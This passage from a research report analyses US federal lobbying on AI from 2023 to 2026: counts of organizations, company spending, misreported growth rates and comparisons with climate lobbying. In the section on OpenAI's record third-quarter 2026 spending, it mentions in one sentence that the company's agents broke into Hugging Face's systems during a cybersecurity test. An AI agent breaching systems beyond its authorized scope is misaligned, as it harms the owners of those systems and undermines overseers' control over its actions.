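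The most important newcomer in Izaguirre's chart is Andreessen Horowitz, with $330,000 of lobbying on all issues. The firm did not register in its own name until the third quarter of 2023, but outside lobbyists may have reported work for it earlier. If so, the best-known investor in the accelerationist opposition was already lobbying on AI by the end of March 2023, two months before the statement on extinction risk and seven months before the executive order. However, a mention of AI in a lobbying report does not show what the firm wanted.

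The steep rise began in the second quarter of 2023, when the count grew by 106 organizations, and it grew by another 88 in the third. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause had come out in March, and the Senate hearings and the extinction statement followed in May. Because the reports are quarterly, they can't be used to separate the effects of these events.

The comparison with Biden's order is much clearer, because he signed it on 30 October, a month after the third quarter ended. By the end of that quarter, over 350 organizations had reported lobbying on AI in 2023, more than three-quarters of the full-year total. That was at least 192 more than in all of 2022. The full-year increase was 293, so about two-thirds of the rise came before the order. The true share is probably higher, because this compares nine months of 2023 with twelve months of 2022, and organizations that first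 reported in the fourth quarter may have started lobbying in the four weeks before Biden signed.

The number of organizations starting to lobby on AI each quarter also did not rise after the order. At least 221 organizations joined the first quarter's 129 over the next two quarters, or about 110 a quarter, and about 100 more joined in the fourth. OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023 and registered only near the end of the year. Four days before the order, Axios (2023) was already describing a new wave of AI lobbying.

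Cheng and Tanglis nevertheless attribute the growth in 2023 partly to the order. Their main evidence is lobbying of the White House, where the number of lobbyist-client pairs rose by 188 percent, from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth. But AI lobbying was growing everywhere during that period, and the number of organizations in OpenSecrets' count had already risen by 150 percent by the third quarter. The order may well have drawn some lobbyists to the White House, but it cannot explain an increase that had mostly happened before it was signed.

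Their argument is stronger if organizations lobbied in anticipation of an order. They cite a Politico report of 20 June 2023 that Biden's staff were meeting regularly to develop an AI strategy, so organizations that began lobbying in the third quarter could have expected some kind of order. This explanation is harder to extend to the second quarter, which had ten days left when the report appeared and accounts for more than half of the growth between the first quarter and the third.

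### The first half of 2025

From 2024 to 2025, the annual totals rose by 19 percent in OpenSecrets' count and by 25 percent in Public Citizen's. A Financial Times analysis from July 2025 seems to contradict them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), the newspaper found that more than 500 organizations lobbied on AI between January and June 2025, about the same as in the first half of 2024 but almost twice the number for 2023.

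Both can be right if the growth in 2025 came in the second half of the year. OpenSecrets counted 556 organizations in the first half of 2024, according to Li's *AI startups ramp up lobbying efforts to shape future policy*. The count reached 648 for the full year, so 92 organizations appeared only after June. If the first half of 2025 also had about 556, then about 218 more must have appeared after June to bring the total to 774.

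Lobbying firms' revenue from AI work also rose. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put it at $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The total for 2025 was almost $130 million, so the first three quarters averaged about $31 million each. Revenue can also rise because existing clients pay higher fees, so it is only indirect evidence of how many organizations lobbied.

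Differences in method could account for part of the puzzle. The Financial Times published its count in the week the second-quarter reports came out, too early to include late filers. But about 100 organizations would have had to be missing to hide growth of 19 percent, which seems too many for late filing alone. Subtracting the newspaper's half-year figures from OpenSecrets' annual totals is also unreliable unless both used similar search terms. A surge later in the year is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require a quarterly count from a single source.

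During those months, Trump returned to office and the House passed its moratorium on state AI laws. If the number of organizations lobbying on AI was indeed flat, neither event caused a large net increase, although those already lobbying may have done more of it.

A full count for 2026 has to wait for the fourth-quarter reports, which are due in January 2027. The closest figure so far comes from *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), which reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time as AI lobbying grew in the first quarter, many to seek government contracts or simply to follow events. The total may have risen by less than 100, because some older clients will have stopped lobbying.

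Oprysko also reports that lobbying firms earned $53 million from AI work that quarter, 36 percent more than a year earlier. This implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of that year, which Bloomberg Government had called a record. Bloomberg Government must have revised its earlier figures or changed how it identifies AI work, so its estimates from different articles do not form one series.

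### Who the organizations were

Technology companies were about half of the organizations lobbying on AI at the start of 2023. Izaguirre classed 67 of the first-quarter filers as technology, 12 as health care, 12 as universities, and 10 as financial services. For the whole year, Cheng and Tanglis classed 99 of their 566 clients as technology, 63 as advocacy or research groups, 53 as financial services, 53 as education, and 52 as transportation. The two studies sort clients differently, and the search term "autonomous" explains much of the transportation group, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that most of the organizations that began lobbying on AI during 2023 came from outside the technology industry.

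Some of these organizations lobbied Congress on AI issues unrelated to safety rules. OpenSecrets reports that Harvard, Princeton and Stanford lobbied on the CREATE AI Act, a bill to set up public computing and data resources for AI research.

Lobbying on AI continued to spread to other sectors in 2024. According to Truthout, the number of clients lobbying on AI grew by 44 percent overall from 2023 to 2024, by 64 percent in health care and by 96 percent in finance, insurance and real estate. Defense grew more slowly. These percentages are harder to interpret without the underlying counts. If finance, insurance and real estate had about 50 clients in 2023, as Public Citizen's figure for financial services suggests, the sector would have added about 50 more in 2024, or a quarter of the overall increase of roughly 200.

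Public Citizen's own counts of financial services clients, 53 in 2023 and 58 in 2025, are not a reliable check on this growth in finance because the classification changed. For 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady switched to a standard stock-market classification that separates banks, insurers and real estate companies from financial services, and they applied it only to corporate clients. It puts Meta and Google in media and entertainment, and Andreessen Horowitz in financial services, where the firm had more AI lobbyists than any other client. Software and services, the largest group, had 200 corporate clients. Tanglis and O'Grady also identified 57 clients in the wider defense industry, spread over several groups.

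Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs in 2025, or 82 percent, down from 85 percent in 2023. The other 18 percent were unions, universities, advocacy organizations and other non-corporate clients, a group that would include any AI safety nonprofits. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of non-corporate pairs more than doubled, from about 510 to 1,094, while the number of corporate pairs rose by about 73 percent. A little of that growth comes from the newer study's broader search. The corporate share doesn't measure opposition to AI safety rules, because it includes hospitals, retailers and film studios, as well as Anthropic.

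The largest clients in both years were mostly organizations that would have had big lobbying teams anyway.

| Client | AI lobbyists in 2023 | AI lobbyists in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 81 | 91 |
| Intuit | 64 | 51 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 63 |
| Business Roundtable | 42 | 42 |
| Amazon | 35 | 48 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | 33 | 45 |
| Adobe | 31 | 48 |

These seven together had 346 AI lobbyists in 2023 and 388 in 2025, a rise of 12 percent, although the later search was broader. The number of pairs across all clients rose by 72 percent over the same period. Some other clients increased their numbers of AI lobbyists much faster. In 2025 Meta had 55, Scale AI 44 and Andreessen Horowitz 42. None of the three was among the ten largest clients in 2023, when the tenth had 29. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists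 in 2025, the smallest of which had 28.

A ranking of clients by number of lobbyists mostly reflects the size of each client's whole lobbying operation. The Chamber's 91 lobbyists, for example, also worked on many other subjects.

### Errors in the reported growth rates

Several published percentages are wrong, usually because someone misread a correct table. TechCrunch reported that the number of organizations rose 141 percent, from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024. The increase was 41 percent, since 648 is 141 percent of 458. Truthout's figure of 44 percent covers the same two years and fits the earlier count of 451 organizations for 2023, so either percentage is acceptable.

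*AI Lobby Expands* reports a rise of more than 20 percent, from 460 organizations in all of 2023 to over 550 in the first half of 2024. Comparing a full year with a half year greatly understates the growth. A fair comparison would use the first half of 2023, when OpenSecrets' count must have been at least 235, the figure for the second quarter alone. The Financial Times' finding that the half-year count almost doubled from 2023 is a better guide.

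The Hill and a Public Citizen press release also misreport figures from Public Citizen's 2024 study. The Hill reported that the number of clients rose by 120 percent, but it rose by 108 percent, from 272 to 566. The number of lobbyist-client pairs rose by 120 percent, from 1,552 to 3,410. The Hill printed 3,410 as 3,140 and gave the period as 2020 to 2023 instead of 2022 to 2023. It also gave the number of White House lobbyists in the first quarter as 322 instead of 323. For the fourth quarter, the press release, *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, gives 921 and the study gives 931. Only 931 matches the study's reported increase of 188 percent.

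The headline of Common Dreams' *What's Scarier Than Unchecked AI?* (2024) mentions 3,400 corporate AI lobbyists. That figure comes from a count of 3,410 lobbyist-client pairs, and only 85 percent of them, about 2,900, involved corporate clients. The pairs represent 2,136 individual lobbyists, including those who worked for unions and advocacy groups. The study itself makes a smaller error in listing technology companies as about 16 percent of clients, since 99 out of 566 is 17 percent.

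The PDF and web versions of Public Citizen's 2026 study both report that the number of data-center lobbyists grew from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, but the PDF gives the increase as 497 percent and the web page gives it as 449 percent. The exact 2025 figure is 406, so 497 percent is correct. The 449 percent figure seems to be the increase from 2023, when there were 74 lobbyists.

Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs, or 24 percent. The same study reports their share of all AI lobbyists as 30 percent, and Public Citizen's press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, repeats that figure. It is roughly right only as a share of corporate pairs.

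## What AI companies and investors spent on federal lobbying

Spending totals are better than a count of organizations for tracking individual companies, including those that safety rules would bind, because a count gives Meta the same weight as a small start-up. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record for a quarter. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled from a year earlier, while OpenAI's had risen by two-thirds and Nvidia's by 13 percent. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for Meta, the most of any large technology company.

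The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Client | Began lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | October 2023 | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 2023 | at least 0.05 in Q3 | – | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | by 2024 | – | 0.64 | about 5 | about 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Meta | before 2023 | 5.1 in Q3 | – | – | about 7.0 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
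| Andreessen Horowitz | January 2023 | 0.33 in Q1 | at least 0.3 | at least 1.0 | – | – | – |

Press figures conflict for several cells in the table. The companies' own reports are preferable because they include fees to outside lobbying firms. OpenAI's figures through 2025 come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an unsigned dossier that lists the company's reported spending by quarter. They match the $890,000 in OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the $920,000 that Legis1 found for the third quarter.

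Sources disagree most about OpenAI's spending in the first half of 2025. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, gives $1.8 million, while the company's two reports add up to $1.18 million. The higher figure probably counts outside firms' fees twice. Ithildin lists three outside firms that together charged OpenAI between $210,000 and $320,000 a quarter, and adding two quarters of those fees to $1.18 million gives $1.6 million to $1.8 million. The Financial Times's later coverage also supports the lower figure. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, the newspaper found in 2026 that OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of the year, which would be a rise of only 23 percent from $1.8 million.

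Nvidia spent an estimated $5 million, roughly, on federal lobbying in 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $6 million, up from $640,000 in 2024, but its Nvidia figures for 2026 seem to count payments to outside firms twice, and its 2025 figure may do the same. Bloomberg Government describes the Recording Industry Association of America's payments to lobbyists in 2025, just over $1 million, as rivaling Nvidia's, so the estimate subtracts about $1 million from Infobae's total.

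Andreessen Horowitz probably had its own lobbyists before the pause letter and the extinction statement. Its registration for in-house lobbying took effect on 1 January 2023. Axios reported that the firm's in-house lobbying began in the third quarter of that year, but the earlier date fits Izaguirre's count, which includes $330,000 for the first quarter.

AI safety may have had little to do with that decision. Congress.wiki shows the firm lobbying on banking rules, digital asset oversight, money laundering and tax. Once it had lobbyists for those subjects, it could add AI at little extra cost. Other venture investors lobby much less, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the firm's spending. All Global News' *a16z Lobbies Washington*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that Andreessen Horowitz had spent $1.49 million partway through one year, slightly more than the venture industry's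 trade association. Sequoia Capital had spent $120,000 over the same period.

### What lobbying firms earned from AI

Bloomberg Government estimates that the lobbying firms companies hire received almost $420 million in AI-related income from 2019 through 2025, nearly $300 million of it since the start of 2023. That leaves about $120 million for 2019 through 2022, or about $30 million a year. Income then averaged about $85 million a year in 2023 and 2024 and reached almost $130 million in 2025.

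Bloomberg Government makes these estimates by searching lobbying firms' reports for a long list of terms and adding up the income on the reports that match. The list includes "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", but also "GPU", "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses". A report that mentions AI once among ten subjects can add its full amount to the total. The estimates leave out reports that companies file for themselves, so most of the cost of OpenAI's or Meta's own lobbying staff is missing.

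This income includes fees from AI companies' opponents as well as from the companies themselves. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid more to registered lobbyists in 2025 than Apple, Anthropic or the chipmaker AMD did. Musicians and publishers want to stop AI companies from training on their work without payment.

### Increases and the events around them

The table compares some of the largest increases with policy events and with other likely causes.

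| Increase | Size | Safety events nearby | Other likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Q2 2024 | $340,000 to $480,000 | Before California's legislature passed SB 1047 | Copyright, deepfakes |
| OpenAI, Q3 2025 | $620,000 to $920,000 | After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act; mostly before Newsom signed SB 53 | Copyright, data centers, federal contracts |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $0.64 million to about $5 million | After two losses; gains followed from July | Chip exports |
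| Andreessen Horowitz's outside firms, 2025 | about $0.3 million to $1 million | After two losses; gains followed from July | An ally in office |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | about $1 million or less to $1.56 million | After Hochul signed the RAISE Act | Dispute with the Pentagon |
| Nvidia, Q3 2026 | $1.25 million to $2.15 million | Same quarter as Illinois's SB 315 | Chip exports, competition policy, 6G |
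| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $1.20 million to $1.53 million | Same quarter as Illinois's SB 315 | Cybersecurity, copyright |

The rise in OpenAI's lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2025 is the best candidate for countermobilization. It came just after the RAISE Act passed in Albany, in the same quarter that the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws, and while SB 53 was moving through California's legislature. Legis1 linked that quarter's spending to state rules, but also to copyright lawsuits and the need for data centers. Ithildin adds that the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June. In the next quarter, the first full one after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's spending slipped to $890,000. A company reacting mainly to enacted rules would more likely have raised its spending then, especially as the fight over preemption continued in Washington.

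OpenAI's federal lobbying spending after the veto of SB 1047 also fits the reaction account poorly. The company spent $430,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then $510,000, $560,000 and $620,000 in the next three quarters. This was a 44 percent rise over a period in which Newsom vetoed the bill and Trump revoked Biden's order. Spending had fallen from $480,000 to $430,000 in the quarter when the California legislature passed SB 1047 and OpenAI came out against it. That drop is weak evidence about OpenAI's lobbying in Sacramento, because its federal totals probably leave out what it spent there.

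Nvidia's increase stems largely from a dispute over trade with China. The company sells chips to AI developers, while laws such as SB 53 mainly bind the developers. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), Nvidia won approval in late 2025 to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defense bill. One of Nvidia's outside firms reported lobbying on international trade in semiconductors. Some safety advocates also support chip controls, so part of this lobbying may have opposed their position.

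Bloomberg Government found that Andreessen Horowitz's fees to outside lobbying firms more than tripled in 2025, the year Trump took office with Marc Andreessen as an adviser. The increase seems more like a response to having an ally in the White House than to gains in AI safety policy, but annual figures can't show whether most of it came before or after the moratorium on state AI laws failed in July.

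Anthropic's first large increase in lobbying spending of 2026 came only weeks after the RAISE Act was signed, but a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings gave the company a more pressing reason to lobby. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) describes the dispute, and the company's lobbying report lists procurement and its acceptable use policy. Anthropic's spending rose another 26 percent in the second quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company that took its models offline and set off urgent negotiations.

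OpenAI's record lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 also had an immediate cause unrelated to state politics. In July, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) lists cybersecurity assessments, safety oversight and antitrust protection for information sharing among the subjects OpenAI lobbied on that quarter. Some of that lobbying concerned safety policy, but the incident gave OpenAI a reason to discuss it with officials regardless of what Illinois did.

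### Growth of the companies

OpenAI's lobbying spending grew more slowly than its revenue. Garfinkle (2026), drawing on leaked accounts, reports revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Revenue more than tripled while reported lobbying spending rose 70 percent, so lobbying fell from about $480 to about $230 per million dollars of revenue. A company of that size could have increased its lobbying this much without any new threat from safety rules.

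Nvidia's lobbying spending, by contrast, grew roughly eightfold in a single year. Its market value rose about fivefold, from $1.2 trillion to about $6 trillion, over nearly three years. The company's size alone is therefore a weak explanation for the increase in lobbying, which strengthens the case that the dispute over chip exports caused it.

Lobbying spending grew fastest at companies that were still building their Washington offices and changed much less at those with long-established lobbying operations. Between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, Google's quarterly spending rose from $3 million to $3.57 million and Microsoft's from $2.3 million to $2.69 million. Meta spent 16 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2023. All three develop large models and had reason to care about SB 1047 and SB 53. They may have moved existing lobbyists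 onto those bills or fought them in Sacramento, neither of which would necessarily raise their federal spending.

### What one total pays for

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 covers $1.97 million in spending, and its section on the computer industry alone has 25 entries. They include chip exports, military AI, energy infrastructure, health care, children's online safety and the effect of AI on jobs. Two general entries, "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" and "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could easily cover rules against severe risks. An even split among the 25 entries would put about $160,000 toward these two, but the true amount could be far higher or lower.

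Hiring can also raise a company's lobbying total. In its report for the previous quarter, Anthropic (2026) named seven lobbyists and marked three as new, including a former White House liaison to the Senate. It listed contacts with both chambers of Congress and the White House. In the second quarter it added the Commerce and Treasury departments, which fits the dispute over export controls.

OpenAI's filing for the last quarter of 2025 gives far less detail. It describes one area of work as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and names no bill. Searching the filing for SB 53, a federal safety bill or preemption would turn up nothing, even if OpenAI's four lobbyists discussed all three that quarter.

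Bill numbers help only if researchers check what the bills do. Ithildin describes S.2770, which OpenAI lobbied on in 2024, as an AI safety bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* gives its title as the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, so it is about election deepfakes. ProPublica lists other bills that an outside firm worked on for OpenAI, including the CREATE AI Act and one on managing AI risks in federal agencies.

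### Anthropic as a counterexample

Anthropic spent $5.64 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, about 50% more than OpenAI's $3.75 million. This higher spending does not show stronger opposition to AI safety rules. Legis1 reports that Anthropic supported state AI safety laws and opposed the Trump administration's proposed ban on state AI rules. Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First, an advocacy group that backs candidates who favor safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

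Counting Anthropic's lobbying as spending for AI safety would be equally wrong, because the company had military contracts to protect, government limits on its own models to negotiate, and an interest in faster permits for data centers. A company can support a transparency law in California and still lobby for commercial advantage in Washington, so Anthropic's spending belongs in a total for AI companies rather than in one for or against safety rules.

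POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, which matters for claims about the industry as a whole. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but Anthropic accounted for 36 percent of what it, OpenAI and Nvidia together reported spending in the third quarter of 2026.

### Blocking rules or building a permanent presence

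Watchdogs tend to see the spending as an attempt to prevent regulation. The Revolving Door Project, for example, describes OpenAI's lobbying of Congress this way. Steinhauser attributes the companies' political spending to public demands for accountability. His account is close to the view that opposition arose in reaction to policy gains, but he names public opinion as the trigger and no particular policy gain. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the companies want both to deter regulation and to win government support for their industry.

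Lobbyists say AI companies deal with the government in a growing number of ways. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy compares AI companies to chipmakers facing export controls, telecoms firms building networks, defense contractors and social media platforms facing lawsuits, all at once. Tony Samp, who has lobbied for OpenAI, emphasizes that the government is valuable as a customer and as a public endorser of new technology. Others talk about guiding officials who are still learning about AI.

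The subjects in the filings fit Kak's and Hoefer's accounts better than an effort devoted mainly to safety rules. OpenAI's hiring also suggests that it expects to keep lobbying for the long term. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reports that OpenAI recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google as disputes over data centers and energy grew. But a permanent lobbying office can also fight safety bills, and a company can try to prevent binding rules by offering voluntary ones. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI worked with the White House on a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity evaluation before release. OpenAI may have supported the order to cooperate on safety, to prevent mandatory testing, or both.

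## Separating opposition from the growth of an industry

AI lobbying would have grown somewhat even if nobody had proposed a safety law, because organizations start lobbying for reasons that don't involve an opposing movement. Researchers have closely studied three of these reasons: government activity on an issue, the fixed costs of setting up a lobbying operation, and company size. Their findings help show how much of the growth can be explained only by a countermovement.

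### Lobbying without an opposing movement

Congressional hearings predict lobbying more consistently than federal spending or the number of businesses in a field. *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005) compared the number of lobbying reports across dozens of issue areas, from aviation to welfare, between 1996 and 2000. In its simplest model, each additional hearing in a year was associated with about 1.7 more reports from organizations that lobbied for themselves and 2.9 more from outside lobbyists. In a model that also included the number of firms, every 10,000 additional firms in a field were associated with about three more reports from such organizations and four more from outside lobbyists.

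However, an issue that is heavily lobbied one year is usually heavily lobbied the next. Once the model also controlled for earlier lobbying, the number of firms was no longer a significant predictor. Hearings were still associated with more lobbying, but the estimates fell to 0.25 and 2.0 reports per hearing, and the 0.25 estimate was only weakly significant.

Leech and colleagues expect government attention to draw both supporters and opponents, since a business that dislikes regulation has to follow it too. The 2023 hearings on AI should therefore have brought in clients of every kind. But the study's estimates of the effect of hearings are too small to explain the whole rise in lobbying. OpenSecrets' count grew by 106 organizations between the first and second quarters of 2023. At about 2.2 additional reports per hearing, that growth would have required nearly 50 additional hearings on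 AI, while the average issue in the study had 12 hearings in a whole year.

The study is only a rough guide because it mostly compares different issues with each other. The number of reports on taxation or unemployment hardly changed over those four years, so the study had little change to explain. The data on firms cover just two years, during which the number of firms was fairly stable. The number of AI firms has grown quickly, so the study is weak evidence against commercial growth as a cause.

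A follow-up, *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009), also casts some doubt on Biden's executive order as a trigger. It found that presidential activity draws lobbying away from Congress and reduces total lobbying, at least on issues where presidents are traditionally active. AI may be too new to be one of those issues.

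Whether an individual company lobbies depends mostly on fixed costs and the company's size. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied in any of those years, and those that did had about four times the sales of those that did not. A company that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next. In a typical year, 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

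Their explanation is that starting to lobby is expensive. A company has to find lobbyists, teach them its business and build relationships with officials, and it would rather not pay for that twice. Size matters more for whether a company lobbies than for how much it spends. Among companies that lobby, the correlation between sales and lobbying spending is only 0.28.

New lobbying clients also tend to increase their spending for ordinary reasons. In Kerr and colleagues' data, the median company spent $74,000 at first and later levelled off at around $200,000, about 2.7 times as much. OpenAI spent $260,000 in its first quarter of lobbying, at the end of 2023, and averaged about $750,000 a quarter in 2025, or 2.9 times as much. That growth was close to normal for a new client, although the amounts were far larger. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was spending 5.9 times its starting amount,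 which is harder to explain as a new client's ordinary growth.

Because lobbying tends to persist, a veto or a repeal is also unlikely to empty the register. A company that hired lobbyists to fight SB 1047 would probably have kept them after Newsom vetoed it. The issues those lobbyists work on are more informative than whether the company still employs them, because companies change issues easily. About 60 percent of the companies that lobbied in two consecutive years changed the set of issues they reported.

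The same study includes a case in which policy clearly did cause lobbying. In 2004 the annual cap on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 because earlier legislation had expired. Among 171 large companies with many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 to 12 percent within a year. Half of the companies that lobbied on it in 2004 had not done so in 2003, but all of them had lobbied on something. Of the 3,260 companies in the full sample, Nike was the only one that began lobbying on skilled immigration after 2003 without having lobbied at all in the previous three years.

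So a real threat doubled the lobbying on an issue, even though almost no company registered for the first time. If developers reacted to an AI safety bill the same way, existing clients would add AI to their reports, and a keyword count could not distinguish that reaction from relabelling.

### How climate lobbying followed the legislative calendar

The closest precedent for a study of AI lobbying is *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018), which covers federal lobbying on climate change from 2000 to 2016. Brulle searched almost two million lobbying records from OpenSecrets for twelve terms, including "climate change", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 relevant reports. He then estimated each sector's spending on climate lobbying from the share of its reports that mentioned climate. If 5 percent of the utilities' reports in a year did, he counted 5 percent of their lobbying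 money that year as climate lobbying.

The total was just over $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transportation companies $252 million. Environmental groups accounted for about 3 percent. Environmental groups and renewable energy companies together spent about a tenth as much as the main business associations and the industries that produce or use fossil fuels.

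Brulle also set the spending beside what Congress was doing.

| Congress | Hearings on climate | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–02 | 18 | 64 | 58.1 |
| 2003–04 | 7 | 80 | 57.7 |
| 2005–06 | 20 | 100 | 92.5 |
| 2007–08 | 157 | 124 | 442.8 |
| 2009–10 | 107 | 248 | 715.5 |
| 2011–12 | 41 | 114 | 315.3 |
| 2013–14 | 53 | 234 | 228.9 |
| 2015–16 | 51 | 92 | 153.8 |

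Across the eight Congresses, lobbying spending correlated with the number of hearings (0.80) and the number of bills (0.72). But the exceptions suggest lobbyists cared most about whether a bill could pass. From 2007–08 to 2009–10, the number of hearings fell by a third while spending rose by 62 percent (Brulle's text says it doubled). By 2009 Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, and that June the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill limiting carbon emissions. In 2013–14 members introduced almost as many climate bills as in 2009–10, but a divided government was unlikely to enact any of them, and lobbying spending was less than a third of its peak. In Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*, Brulle says fossil fuel interests work hardest to defeat legislation when Congress and the president are both ready to act.

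Spending fell by 56 percent in the Congress after Republicans won the House. Much of the earlier rise was probably a response to legislation, since relabelling would not easily produce such a fall. But spending in 2015–16 was still more than two and a half times its 2001–02 level, as one would expect if organizations tend to keep lobbying once they start.

AI lobbying has not followed this pattern. In the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked Biden's order, the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose by about a fifth. It should have fallen if AI lobbying depended on the threat of safety rules as heavily as climate lobbying seems to have depended on the threat of carbon limits. The comparison is imperfect because Brulle measures spending rather than the number of organizations, and Congress considered a moratorium for part of 2025 that would have affected every company subject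 to state AI laws.

Brulle calls this part of his work "primarily anecdotal". He has eight data points and does not control for other factors, such as energy prices. Search terms like "renewable energy" also pick up companies that were asking for subsidies.

His sectors don't correspond to sides in the dispute, either. He cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that utilities with a lot of natural gas capacity lobbied for climate legislation, while those that depended on coal lobbied against it. Delmas and colleagues found that the companies with the lowest and the highest emissions lobbied most, because both had a lot at stake. AI developers may be similarly divided, since a company that already tests its models carefully could gain from a law that makes its competitors do the same.

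Grumbach found that some companies belonged to a coalition supporting climate legislation and, at the same time, to another opposing it. He argues that they preferred no law but wanted to influence any law that passed. They stopped lobbying for legislation as soon as the threat of a law was gone. An AI company's support for a mild safety bill could similarly be a precaution against a stricter one, or it could be sincere.

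### Could relabelling explain the growth?

Public Citizen's figures allow a check on relabelling. Tanglis and O'Grady list the number of lobbyists who reported AI work beside OpenSecrets' count of all federal lobbyists, and subtracting the first from the second gives the number who did not report AI work.

| Year | All federal lobbyists | Reported AI | Did not report AI | Growth in AI lobbyists |
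| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 12,663 | 1,332 | 11,331 | |
| 2023 | 12,913 | 2,210 | 10,703 | 66% |
| 2024 | 13,028 | 3,101 | 9,927 | 40% |
| 2025 | 13,699 | 3,570 | 10,129 | 15% |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of lobbyists who reported working on AI rose by 2,238, while the total number of lobbyists rose by 1,036. The number of those who did not report working on AI therefore fell by 1,202. If nobody had left the profession, at least 1,202 people who were already lobbying in 2022 must have added AI to their work.

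The number of AI lobbyists rose by 1,769 over 2023 and 2024, while the total number of lobbyists rose by only 365, which is consistent with relabelling. In 2025, however, the total rose by 671 and the number of AI lobbyists by 469, so newcomers to lobbying could account for all of that year's growth in AI lobbyists.

But people leave lobbying, and the annual totals show only the net change. Suppose 1,300 lobbyists, about a tenth, leave each year and are replaced. Over three years, that makes 3,900 replacements on top of the 1,036 additional lobbyists, or more than 4,900 newcomers. If enough of these newcomers worked on AI, they could account for all the growth even if no existing lobbyist switched to AI. The number who switched could be anywhere from zero to well over 1,202.

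Even a confirmed switch may reflect new work rather than a new label for old work. A tax lobbyist who starts working against an AI bill has changed what she works on, as did the lobbyists who began lobbying on visas in 2004.

Lobbying reports name individual lobbyists, so a researcher could settle much of this by looking up the 3,570 AI lobbyists of 2025 in the 2022 reports. Any who are missing are probably new to lobbying. For the rest, the researcher would check whether they had the same client then and how they described the work.

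Two defense contractors, for example, reported AI in defense budget lobbying that they would have done anyway. In the OpenSecrets article that Truthout reprinted, Lockheed Martin listed artificial intelligence in the same entry as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35. Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder, reported "FORTIS AI" alongside submarines and aircraft carriers. The article also describes companies giving the AI label to existing analytics and targeting systems in the late 2010s, well before ChatGPT.

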